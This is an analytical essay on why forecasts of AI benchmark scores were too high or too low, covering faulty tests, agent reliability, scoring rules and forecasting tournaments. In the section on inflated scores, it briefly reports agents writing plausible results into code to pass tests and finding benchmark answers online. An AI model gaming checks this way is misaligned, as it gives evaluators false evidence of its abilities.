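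That argument also used an outdated mix of problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, which appears to be Ho's post from May, notes that by February 2025 the split was 20% undergraduate, 40% graduate and 40% research. With that split, the same reasoning would have given 60%.

The post also includes a good test of how well the levels predict scores. Epoch AI had held a competition at MIT in which eight teams, about forty people in all, spent four and a half hours on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Because the competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, Epoch AI reweighted the results by level. This implied that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but its measured score was 19%, so a forecast that relied on the levels could easily have been off by a factor of two.

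Epoch AI put a meaningful human score between 30% and 50%, and the post predicted that AI would probably be unambiguously above that range by the end of 2025. The official result was 40.7%, in the middle of the range.

### The benchmark had many faulty problems

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the part of the benchmark that the survey had asked about and removed another five, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

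Forecasters had expected far fewer errors. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved to "no", one listed reason for doubt was an error rate of "probably 10%".

GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, in time for the survey's deadline, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives the model's score on the corrected problems as 67%. That is 26 points above the official result and 16 above the later group's median. On this evidence, Ho was right that models would be able to solve clearly more than half of the problems by the end of the year, and even a forecast of 75% would have been only eight points too high.

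The later forecasts were still overestimates under the survey's rules, because respondents were predicting the score on the benchmark as it was at the time. The corrected score also does not show that they judged the pace of progress correctly, because faulty problems would have lowered o3's score too, and both the starting point and the result might have been higher on a sound test. But the case that o3 led people to overestimate what models would be able to do by December 2025 is now weak.

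### Extending a line from the top of a step

A benchmark's best score stays flat until someone announces a better system, and then it jumps. Suppose it jumps by 12 points every six months, an average of two points a month. A forecaster who extends that average 11 months from the day after a jump will predict a rise of 22 points. Only one more jump happens in that time, so the actual rise is 12 points.

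If the same forecaster had made the 11-month forecast the day before the jump, the predicted gain of 22 points would have been slightly too low, because two jumps would have followed and raised the score by 24. Both forecasts use the correct long-run rate, and the first has a large error only because it starts just after a jump.

Estimating the rate from a short period around the jump makes the error much larger. If the forecaster had only two months of data, the 12-point jump would look like a rate of six points a month, and extending that rate for 11 months would predict a 66-point rise.

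FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 raised the best score by 22 points, a rate of at least 11 points a month. At that rate, the score would have reached 100% in less than seven more months. The survey's respondents were much more cautious. Their later median forecast implied a further rise of about 27 points in a year, slightly more than o3's gain, but the actual rise was about 17 points.

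Traders on Manifold expected a higher score. A small version of the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* closed on 12 February 2025 with 14 traders. Its prices imply a 59% chance of a score of at least 50% and a median of about 56%, which was about 15 points too high. Traders gave the highest probability, 38%, to the 65–100% range. With so few traders, this is weaker evidence than the survey, but it points to the same error.

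### A second jump, on ARC-AGI-2

In February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think raised the best score on ARC-AGI-2 from about 54% to 84.6%. Manifold had a market on whether any model would score above 90% before April. One trader commented on an 18-point rise to 48%, so the market's probability had been about 30% shortly before. It was 57% after the new record was posted on the market's page.

Some increase was clearly justified. A model now needed fewer than six more points, although gaining them meant eliminating about a third of the remaining failures. One automated trader had put the chance below 5% because it was using an outdated record of 54%. It raised its estimate to about 40% after receiving the new score.

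The price then fell to 20% within about a week, as a later copy of the Manifold page shows. This was before the market's creator narrowed the rules on 24 February. The approaching deadline explains only a small part of the fall. If the 57% had reflected a constant daily chance of success over the remaining 43 days, the price would still have been about 51% a week later. Traders seem to have decided that they had expected too much from the jump.

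The market's creator then ruled that general-purpose harnesses could count, but not ones built specifically for ARC-AGI. This excluded a system from the start-up Confluence Labs that had scored 97.9% on the public tasks. The market's probability was 32% in one copy of the Manifold page made after the ruling and 18% in the last copy, when 63 people had traded.

The market used play money, and some of its traders were badly informed. With 27 days left, an automated trader bet against success on the grounds that the best single models scored between 30% and 50%, even though Deep Think had scored 84.6% weeks earlier. The fall from 57% to 20% is still better evidence of overreaction than a single "yes" or "no" outcome would be.

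### Ignoring o3 would have been worse

Respondents who raised their FrontierMath forecasts after o3 were right to do so. The error of the median forecast fell from about 30 points to 10. On the log-odds scale, it fell by more than three-quarters, from about 1.75 to 0.40. A forecast that accepted o3's 24% but assumed no further progress for a year would have been 17 points too low, a larger error than the later median's.

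Some bullish forecasts made after the announcement were correct. In an earlier version of the FrontierMath market, traders on Manifold put an 89% chance on a score of at least 30%, and they were right that o3's score would soon be surpassed. But that version had only 13 traders and grouped all scores from 30% to 100% together, so we can't tell whether they expected 35% or 90%.

The announcement also showed that some forecasts had been far too cautious. On Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), the median prediction of four forecasters was that AI would reach that score on the original ARC puzzles in July 2026. The question resolved the day OpenAI announced o3, about a year and a half before the median date.

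By autumn 2025, FrontierMath forecasters had become too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported in October that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. One trader took this as a sign that a single model might soon reach 70%. But in late October, the 113 traders in the main version of the Manifold market put a 73% chance on a year-end score below 40%, and a 57% chance on one below 35%. The score turned out to be at least 40%, so most of them had bet too low, even though they had ten months more information than the survey's later respondents.

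## Did unreliable agents and faulty tests hold scores down?

Unreliable agents could account for most of the AI 2025 survey's seven-point overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, but the evidence is indirect. Faulty tests explain less of it. The benchmark had many, but later models passed most of them anyway, and some forecasters had already allowed for a ceiling of around 90%.

Having a model try the same tasks several times can help show whether unreliable agents or faulty tests held scores down. An unreliable agent solves many tasks on some attempts but not others, so it solves far more in several attempts than in one. If a faulty test rejects even correct work, extra attempts don't help, and scores level off below 100%. Tasks that are too hard for the model produce the same pattern. To tell whether a task is faulty or just too hard, someone has to check it or wait for a better model to solve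 it.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the task about 67% of the time (0.98^20). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time, and at 99.5%, about 90%. The first halving of the error rate adds about 15 percentage points, and the second adds only about nine.

By this arithmetic, going from 80.9%, the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025, to the survey's forecast of 88% requires the error rate per step to fall from about 1.05% to 0.64%. A fairly modest overestimate of how quickly that rate would fall could therefore explain the whole gap between the forecast and the actual score.

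The calculation assumes that the chance of getting a step right doesn't depend on earlier steps, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. In practice, a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. If an agent with a 2% error rate catches and fixes half of its errors, it has an 82% chance of completing the task instead of 67%. Mistakes can also be linked, because an agent that misreads the instructions will probably get many later steps wrong, and may misread them the same way next time. The formula shows why small errors matter on long tasks, but these assumptions make it unsuitable for predicting a benchmark score.

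Two measures together show how erratic an agent is. Pass@k is the share of tasks that it solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. Two agents with the same ordinary benchmark score, such as 67%, can differ on both measures. If one agent has a 67% chance of solving each task, its pass@3 is 96% and its pass^3 is 30%. If the other always solves the same two-thirds of the tasks and never solves the rest, both of its figures are 67%.

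### Repeated attempts on SWE-bench Verified

Choosing among several attempts raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 7.5 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by eight, according to comments on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*. Both models could therefore solve some problems that they didn't solve reliably. There may be more of these problems than the gains show, because a selector sometimes picks a wrong attempt when a right one is available.

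If Claude Opus 4.5, which set the 80.9% record, had gained as many points, it would have scored 88% or 89%, about the survey's median forecast. But gains usually shrink as scores approach 100%. An equal rise in log-odds would have raised its score to 86% or 87%, leaving one or two points of the forecast's error unexplained.

Epoch AI's runs suggest a similar figure. The models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, six points more than the best single score. That 87% is only a rough guide to what a perfectly reliable agent would have scored. It may be too high, because some problems may have been within reach of only one model, or too low, because a model that tried every problem many times might have solved some that no model solved in these runs. The harness may also have held the models back, since Epoch AI reports that a major upgrade to it in February 2026 raised scores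 significantly.

That left about 65 problems that none of those models had solved. Claude Mythos Preview must have solved at least about 35 of them to score 93.9%. So at least half of its 13-point gain over the previous record came from problems that every earlier model in Epoch AI's runs had failed. Greater consistency on the other problems can account for at most about six points.

### Two estimates of the faults

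In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), Brand and Denain explain how they arrived at Epoch AI's estimate that 5–10% of the problems were faulty. They found 85 problems that none of the five best entries on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Also applying that rate to problems that only one or two of the entries had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

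If no model could pass the faulty problems, the highest possible score would be between 90% and 95%. That is above the survey's forecast of 88%, so faults at this rate didn't make the forecast impossible. Some respondents expected the benchmark to saturate at around 90%, so they had already allowed for such faults.

OpenAI found many more faults. When it stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, it noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the models or the problems were responsible. It selected 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault a reviewer reported. They found serious faults in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of the sample and 16% of the whole benchmark.

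In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide. For example, the description of a problem from the mathematics library SymPy covered one bug, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

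If all 82 problems had been unsolvable, no system could have scored above 83.6%. The forecasts of 85%, 87%, 88% and 90% would have been impossible to achieve, and the record of 80.9% would have been close to the maximum.

### Models passed many of the faulty tests

Later scores show that most of the 82 problems were not impossible. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, averaged over five attempts at each problem, so it failed about 22 problems in a typical run. Even if all 22 were among the 82, it passed about 60 of the problems that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty.

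The high scores surprised some people who followed the benchmark closely. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos system card preview* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and hadn't been sure 93.9% was possible.

A model can pass an unfair test by guessing what it requires or by remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem over 15 turns, using different approaches to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern exactly when given only the identifier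 of the Django problem about usernames ending in a line break.

Narrow tests can make a model look unreliable. If a fix passes only when it happens to use the function name in the test, the model may pass on one attempt and fail on the next with equally good code. Some of the gain from repeated attempts could come from such lucky guesses.

The two estimates of the fault rate differ partly because models can sometimes pass a faulty test. The 95.5% score implies that fewer than 5% of the problems were beyond every model, which is close to Epoch AI's lower figure. OpenAI's 16% is better understood as the share of problems on which a correct fix could fail. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Brand and Denain also counted unfair tests and deliberately used strict criteria. They rejected one problem because its description mentioned negative hours but its tests also checked negative minutes.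 OpenAI's sample probably included easier problems than theirs, yet had a higher fault rate, so its reviewers must have noticed more faults or judged them more harshly.

It is harder to say how much models' memory of training data contributed to the later scores. If models passed the faulty tests only because they had seen the answers in training, a model without that knowledge might still have stopped near 84%. *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up at every threshold of a filter for memorised solutions. This is evidence against simple copying, but such a filter may miss background knowledge like the name of the `edit_only` parameter.

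OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but it had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, yet the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This was possible partly because some faulty tests are too lenient and pass incomplete fixes. Engineers considered 34.1% of the tasks broken, including the 9.4% of tasks that had this fault. Lenient tests are only part of the explanation, because the best score could not have passed about 75% if all the other broken tasks had been impossible. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

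Lenient tests raise scores on SWE-bench Verified too. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. These maintainers were strict reviewers, and METR found that they would have accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. Even after allowing for their strictness, the tests passed many AI fixes that the maintainers would not have merged.

### Faults could still slow the rise

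Faulty tests can lower a score without setting a ceiling. If the best system at the end of 2025 passed 31 of the 82 faulty problems, as GPT-5.2 did, it solved about 374 of the other 418, or 89%, which is slightly above the survey's forecast.

This comparison is too generous to the forecasters. OpenAI looked for faults only among problems that o3 had trouble with, so removing the faulty ones also removes some of the hardest problems and would raise the score even if the tests had been fair. The faults were also present when the survey opened, so forecasters who extrapolated from past scores were using results that the faults had already lowered. The faults would have misled those forecasters only to the extent that they lowered later scores more than earlier ones. They probably did, because unfair tests account for a growing share of failures as models solve the other problems.

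### Direct measurements of reliability

The most detailed study of agents' reliability found slow improvement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and customer service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The makers of τ-bench were already using pass^k in 2024.

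The study's measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task counts as 1 if a model solves it on all five attempts or on none, 0.36 if the model solves it four times, and 0.04 if the model solves it three times.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and newer models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning.

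Slow progress on this measure doesn't imply slow progress in scores. A model that fails every task every time has a perfect consistency of 1. When it starts to solve some tasks on some attempts, its score goes up and its consistency goes down. The study also used one harness per benchmark, so other harnesses might give different results.

Faulty tests and inconsistency also had separate effects on τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the models' accuracy rose significantly, but their consistency did not reliably improve.

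Even very capable models can be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try and could solve every family at least once. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if a model answered every variant correctly on every repeat.

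If 3% of answers were wrong at random, a model that tried each of the four variants twice would get all eight right 78% of the time. The measured figure is higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed in testing, which makes the results look worse than they would on a random set of easy questions. The exam doesn't test agents, so it can't measure how often errors build up over a long task.

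*EarthRecord*, a November 2026 study of agents that analyse satellite images, compares one attempt directly with several, because each model answered 226 questions three times. The percentages below are calculated from the counts it gives for four of its 12 models.

| Model | Average score | Right at least once | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
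| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 62.8% | 18.6% |

Extra attempts helped the weaker models much more than the stronger ones. GPT-6 Luna gained 22 points from three attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained only about two. Of Opus 5.5's 76 wrong answers, 60 came from the 20 questions it got wrong on all three attempts. Most of the best models' failures on these questions therefore recurred on every attempt, and better consistency alone would have added only a few points.

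A model's consistency also depends on the task. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) compared two models on 25 solvable engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three, although their first-run scores were too close to separate them with confidence. Sol was more consistent on the satellite questions, answering 190 correctly every time, compared with Astra's 174.

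### Which overestimates could unreliability explain?

On SWE-bench Verified, the gains from repeated attempts are large enough to account for most of the survey's overestimate, but less of AI 2027's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% in August 2025. If repeated attempts had raised its log-odds as much as they did for earlier Claude models, it would have scored 81% or 82%, still three or four points below AI 2027's forecast of 85%. AI 2027 also anticipated unreliable agents, since its section on mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents".

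But even a large enough gap doesn't show that unreliability caused the miss. Agents were unreliable in 2024 too, and forecasters extrapolated from scores that already reflected it. Unreliability explains a miss only if consistency improved more slowly than forecasters expected. The study of GAIA and τ-bench makes this plausible, but it covers different tasks, and there are no forecasts of its measures to compare with its results. The repeated-attempt scores also come from models older than Claude Opus 4.5. So the explanation is a conjecture, even for the survey's forecast.

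Unreliable agents or faulty tasks could each explain why official OSWorld scores fell four points short of AI 2027's forecast. Allowing ten attempts per task added about seven points, and Epoch AI judged about a tenth of the tasks to be seriously faulty. Unreliability is an unlikely explanation for the ARC Prize competition, because programs already had two attempts at each puzzle and some traders had misunderstood which systems could enter. Faulty problems are a much better explanation on FrontierMath, where GPT-5.2 scored 26 points higher on the corrected version than in the official result.

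METR's time horizons are evidence that forecasters did not generally overestimate how quickly reliability would improve. The 80% horizon requires more consistent success than the 50% horizon, but it had long grown about as fast. In 2025 it also kept pace with the AI 2027 model's central trajectory.

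## How much of the gap came from testing costs and scoring rules?

Scoring rules could account for about half of AI 2027's error on SWE-bench Verified, but testing costs explain little of any documented overestimate. A forecast of a benchmark's best score can turn out too high even when a system with the predicted ability exists, because nobody tested it or its score didn't count under the benchmark's rules.

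### What it costs to test an agent

Agents are expensive to test because each task can take dozens of steps, and every step calls the model at least once. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000. The average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 on a data analysis benchmark to over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

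*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs for three leading models. One pass through SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and a related benchmark of 517 problems cost up to $2,270. On GAIA, one model cost $122 to run and another cost $1,305. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

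Such sums can stop a university group from testing every new model, but they are small for a company announcing one. Anthropic averaged Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified over ten runs of all 500 problems. Those runs would cost $7,000 to $9,000 at June 2026 prices. Companies routinely reported this benchmark in 2025, so cost is a poor explanation for the forecasts that overestimated scores on it.

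### RE-Bench's incomplete result

RE-Bench is the clearest case of missing tests, since its official score of 1.13 covers only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Google DeepMind left out the other two because they need internet access, not because of cost, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). One is to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions, and the other is to build a harness for programming contest problems.

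Cost probably doesn't explain the lack of RE-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 either. Binksmith and colleagues estimated that the leading runs of 2024 cost between $600 and $1,500.

The test that did take place gave Gemini 3 Pro many chances to score well. Google DeepMind ran the model 24 times on each problem, for up to two hours each time, and estimated the best score it would get in 16 runs. For one problem, Google DeepMind used the average score instead, because the agent can't see its own score there and so couldn't pick its best attempt.

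Testing more models could only have raised the record score, but testing the two missing problems could have raised or lowered it. Gemini 3 Pro would have needed to average about 1.03 on those two problems for its seven-problem average to match the survey's median forecast of 1.1. If it had scored 0.6 on both, its overall average would have been 0.98, and the survey's median, which was nearly exact, would have been an overestimate. A higher score from an untested model would have reduced the errors of Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, whose forecasts for this benchmark were both too high.

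AI 2027 also forecast a score of 1.3 for early 2026. About eight months after *Checking in on AI-2027* was posted, a reader tracking 53 of the scenario's claims commented there that they had seen no clean published result that high. Without tests of the best models, the forecast is unresolved.

Forecasters can also overcorrect for missing test results. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, many survey respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because they might bring more scrutiny. Epoch AI's analyst considered this expectation one of two main reasons the median forecast was 20 points too low.

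### What the survey's rules excluded

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* reproduces the survey's rules for the coding benchmark. A system could use any tools or methods as long as it had no systematic unfair advantage over people and its computing power cost no more than paying a human for the same work. The ban on using the hidden tests to choose among attempts excluded o3's 71.7%, which lowered the starting score. It didn't lower the final score, because other systems had passed 71.7% by the end of 2025.

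The wage limit allows several attempts per problem. At the June 2026 prices, one attempt costs between $1.43 and $1.87. If a programmer earning $60 an hour needed half an hour for a problem, the $30 in wages would cover 16 to 21 attempts, but 256 attempts would cost at least $366.

Applying such a limit requires accurate cost figures, but published figures can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one 50-task run listed at $489.29 and got $41.76. The difference came from how the listing priced cached text, which a model can reuse at a lower price. An error that large could disqualify a valid score, though there is no sign that this happened in the survey. The ARC Prize's computing cap and internet ban had a much larger effect, because they excluded systems that scored more than twice as high as the winner.

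### Should parallel attempts count?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, it scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem and 82% with parallel attempts. The trade publication R&D World explains that the higher score came from having the model make several attempts at each problem, discarding any that broke regression tests it was allowed to see, and using an internal scoring model to choose one of the rest. This method doesn't use the hidden tests to choose an attempt, unlike the one behind o3's best-of-five result.

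Counting parallel attempts cuts AI 2027's error roughly in half. At the end of August 2025, the best single-attempt score was 74.5%, 10.5 points below the forecast of 85%. With parallel attempts, the best score was about 80%, five points below the forecast, and Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% a month later.

*Checking in on AI-2027* argued for counting these scores because benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, not what it costs. It also pointed out that nobody could have bought such results at any price before 2025.

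A commenter objected that Anthropic hadn't said how many attempts it used, and that it had used up to 256 on a different benchmark. The commenter added that the scoring model might work poorly on software projects outside SWE-bench. They also argued that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's parallel score of 70.3% wasn't on the official leaderboard when AI 2027 came out, so AI 2027 probably wasn't referring to such scores.

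The last objection is the most persuasive, because the AI Futures Project used 74.5% as the outcome when it graded its own forecast. Settling the cost objection would require knowing the number of attempts. Whether the scoring model works elsewhere affects how useful the system is, but AI 2027 forecast a score on this benchmark.

Even with parallel attempts, progress was slower than forecast. The commenter calculated that AI 2027 had implied a gain of three points a month from 70%, but the actual gain up to Sonnet 4.5 was two points a month. Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 80.2% with parallel attempts in May, so that record rose by only 1.8 points in four months. The commenter projected that reaching 85% would take nearly seven more months. The single-attempt record passed 85% on 7 April 2026, a little over six months later.

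Counting parallel attempts makes less difference to the survey's error, reducing it from seven points to six. Anthropic had reported a score of 82% in September, but the survey's official result was 80.9%, so the organisers evidently didn't count the higher score. The rules didn't clearly exclude it, because they banned using the hidden tests to choose among attempts but allowed other techniques.

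A score from parallel attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, which set the 80.9% record, might have reduced the gap further. Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.8 points from parallel attempts, less than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. If Opus 4.5 had gained as much as Sonnet 4.5, it would have scored about 86% with the gain measured in points, or 85% with it measured in log-odds. The survey's median of 88% would still have been two or three points too high.

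Traders on Manifold were closer than the survey's respondents, but they had many more months of results to go on. In a snapshot from August 2025 or later, they gave a 59% chance to the range from 75% to 85%, which was correct with or without parallel attempts. Their prices imply a median of about 83%.

### When the test itself changes

Forecasts can also miss because the test changes before the target date. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes a benchmark score with an accounting equation:

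Y(m, b, v, p, r, j, t) = h(b, v)[θ(m, t); p, r, j] + ε

Y is the score recorded for model m at time t on version v of benchmark b. θ is the model's underlying ability, and h is the way that version of the benchmark turns ability into a score. The score also depends on the prompts and harness (p), the computing budget (r) and the scoring procedure (j), and ε is random error. Costa doesn't estimate these quantities. The equation shows that a forecaster who extends a line through past scores assumes a rise in Y comes from a rise in θ, not from a change in the test or how someone ran it.

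METR's time horizons show how much a new version can matter. Costa compared the horizons of seven systems on METR's original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with their horizons on its replacement, version 1.1, and fitted this line:

log₂(new horizon) = α + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

With a slope of 1.206, a doubling of the horizon on the old suite becomes a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. METR's first reported doubling time of 207 days would therefore shorten to about 172 days, with no change in the models. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged.

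METR's change of tasks could therefore make a forecast based on the old suite look too cautious, or hide an overestimate. When the AI Futures Project graded its time horizon forecasts, it adjusted for this change and found that progress was 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous AI 2027 graph implied.

Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true slope could be close to 1. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's own estimates have wide ranges.

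METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa calculates that the results are about as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources. Results from the same tasks can share the same errors, so these 52 are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements would be.

That percentage describes only the 62 systems Costa selected, largely to study how computing power relates to capability. He calls the collection an audit sample rather than a census. The concentration matters most for time horizon forecasts, because forecasters extrapolate from METR's measurements, and METR's later measurements determine whether they were right.

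Some changes to a test barely affect scores. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified problems that don't run reliably on its computers. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run, so the actual effect should be far smaller.

### Scores can be too high as well

Leaving strong models untested can only lower the record score, but other testing practices raise it. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents on a web research benchmark located the correct answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results into their code to pass the tests. A harness supplied with a customer service benchmark included real test tasks among its examples.

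Tuning for a particular benchmark also raises scores. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a specialised harness beat a general one in 11 of 12 comparisons. Anthropic used a simple harness to get 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, but it prompted the model to use its tools more than 100 times if possible and to write its own tests first.

The survey's rules also allowed the organisers to lower or reject scores if models had benefited substantially from being trained on the problems. OpenAI later found that leading models had been trained on some of them, but the 80.9% result stood. Lowering it would have made the survey's overestimate larger.

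Higher spending limits might not have raised scores much. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning settings in 36 cases, and the higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21.

### Which overestimates shrink

The table compares the official results with the best alternative scores that someone actually measured. Errors are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Official result | Error | Alternative result | Remaining error |
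|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified, 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 | About 80%, with parallel attempts | 5 |
| AI 2025 survey, SWE-bench Verified, 88% | 80.9% | 7 | 82%, with parallel attempts | 6 |
| AI 2027, OSWorld, 65% | 60.8% | 4 | 60.8%, with any number of attempts | 4 |
| Manifold, ARC Prize 2025, about 37% | 24% | 13 | 54%, with commercial models | None |
| AI 2025 survey after o3, FrontierMath, about 51% | 40.7% | 10 | 67%, on corrected problems | None |

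After adjusting for testing costs and scoring rules, the two coding forecasts are still too high. So is AI 2027's forecast for OSWorld, where accounting for the July 2025 revision would only increase the error. The ARC Prize and FrontierMath overestimates disappear. The FrontierMath forecasters couldn't have known how many problems were faulty, but the ARC Prize forecasters could have accounted for the exclusion of commercial models, which was in place from the start.

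## Do these misses offset the more common underestimates?

The overestimates offset only a small part of the underestimates. In the AI 2025 survey, which fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, the best scores on the four benchmarks measured in percent averaged 6.6 points above the median forecasts, even with the SWE-bench Verified miss included. Most of that difference comes from one benchmark, Cybench, so the respondents' overestimates and underestimates were close to balanced. But nearly all the known errors by larger panels of experts and superforecasters on benchmarks since 2022 were underestimates.

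### Tournaments before 2025

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. For each one he worked out the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. If forecasters don't systematically guess too high or too low and judge their own uncertainty well, a tenth of outcomes should fall below their 10th percentile, half below their median, and so on.

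Across all the questions, the outcomes were consistent with that pattern. But when Prieto split the questions by subject, he found errors that had cancelled out in the total. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. He doubted that some of the non-benchmark questions were very informative about AI, since several concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

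When these forecasters overestimated progress, they were often far off. In these cases, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th percentiles, a range that should contain four times as many outcomes if the forecasts were well calibrated.

Prieto also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated progress. That analysis covered other subjects as well as benchmarks, so it doesn't contradict his result, but it does mean that forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress in general.

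The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives stronger evidence of underestimation. It included 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Three questions asked them to predict AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). Another asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

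| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

How bad these forecasts were depends on whether they count as four surprises or one. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raised scores on all four tests. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four happening would equal the smallest probability in each column, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. In that case, bad luck could partly explain the experts' record, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' record.

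Participants in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

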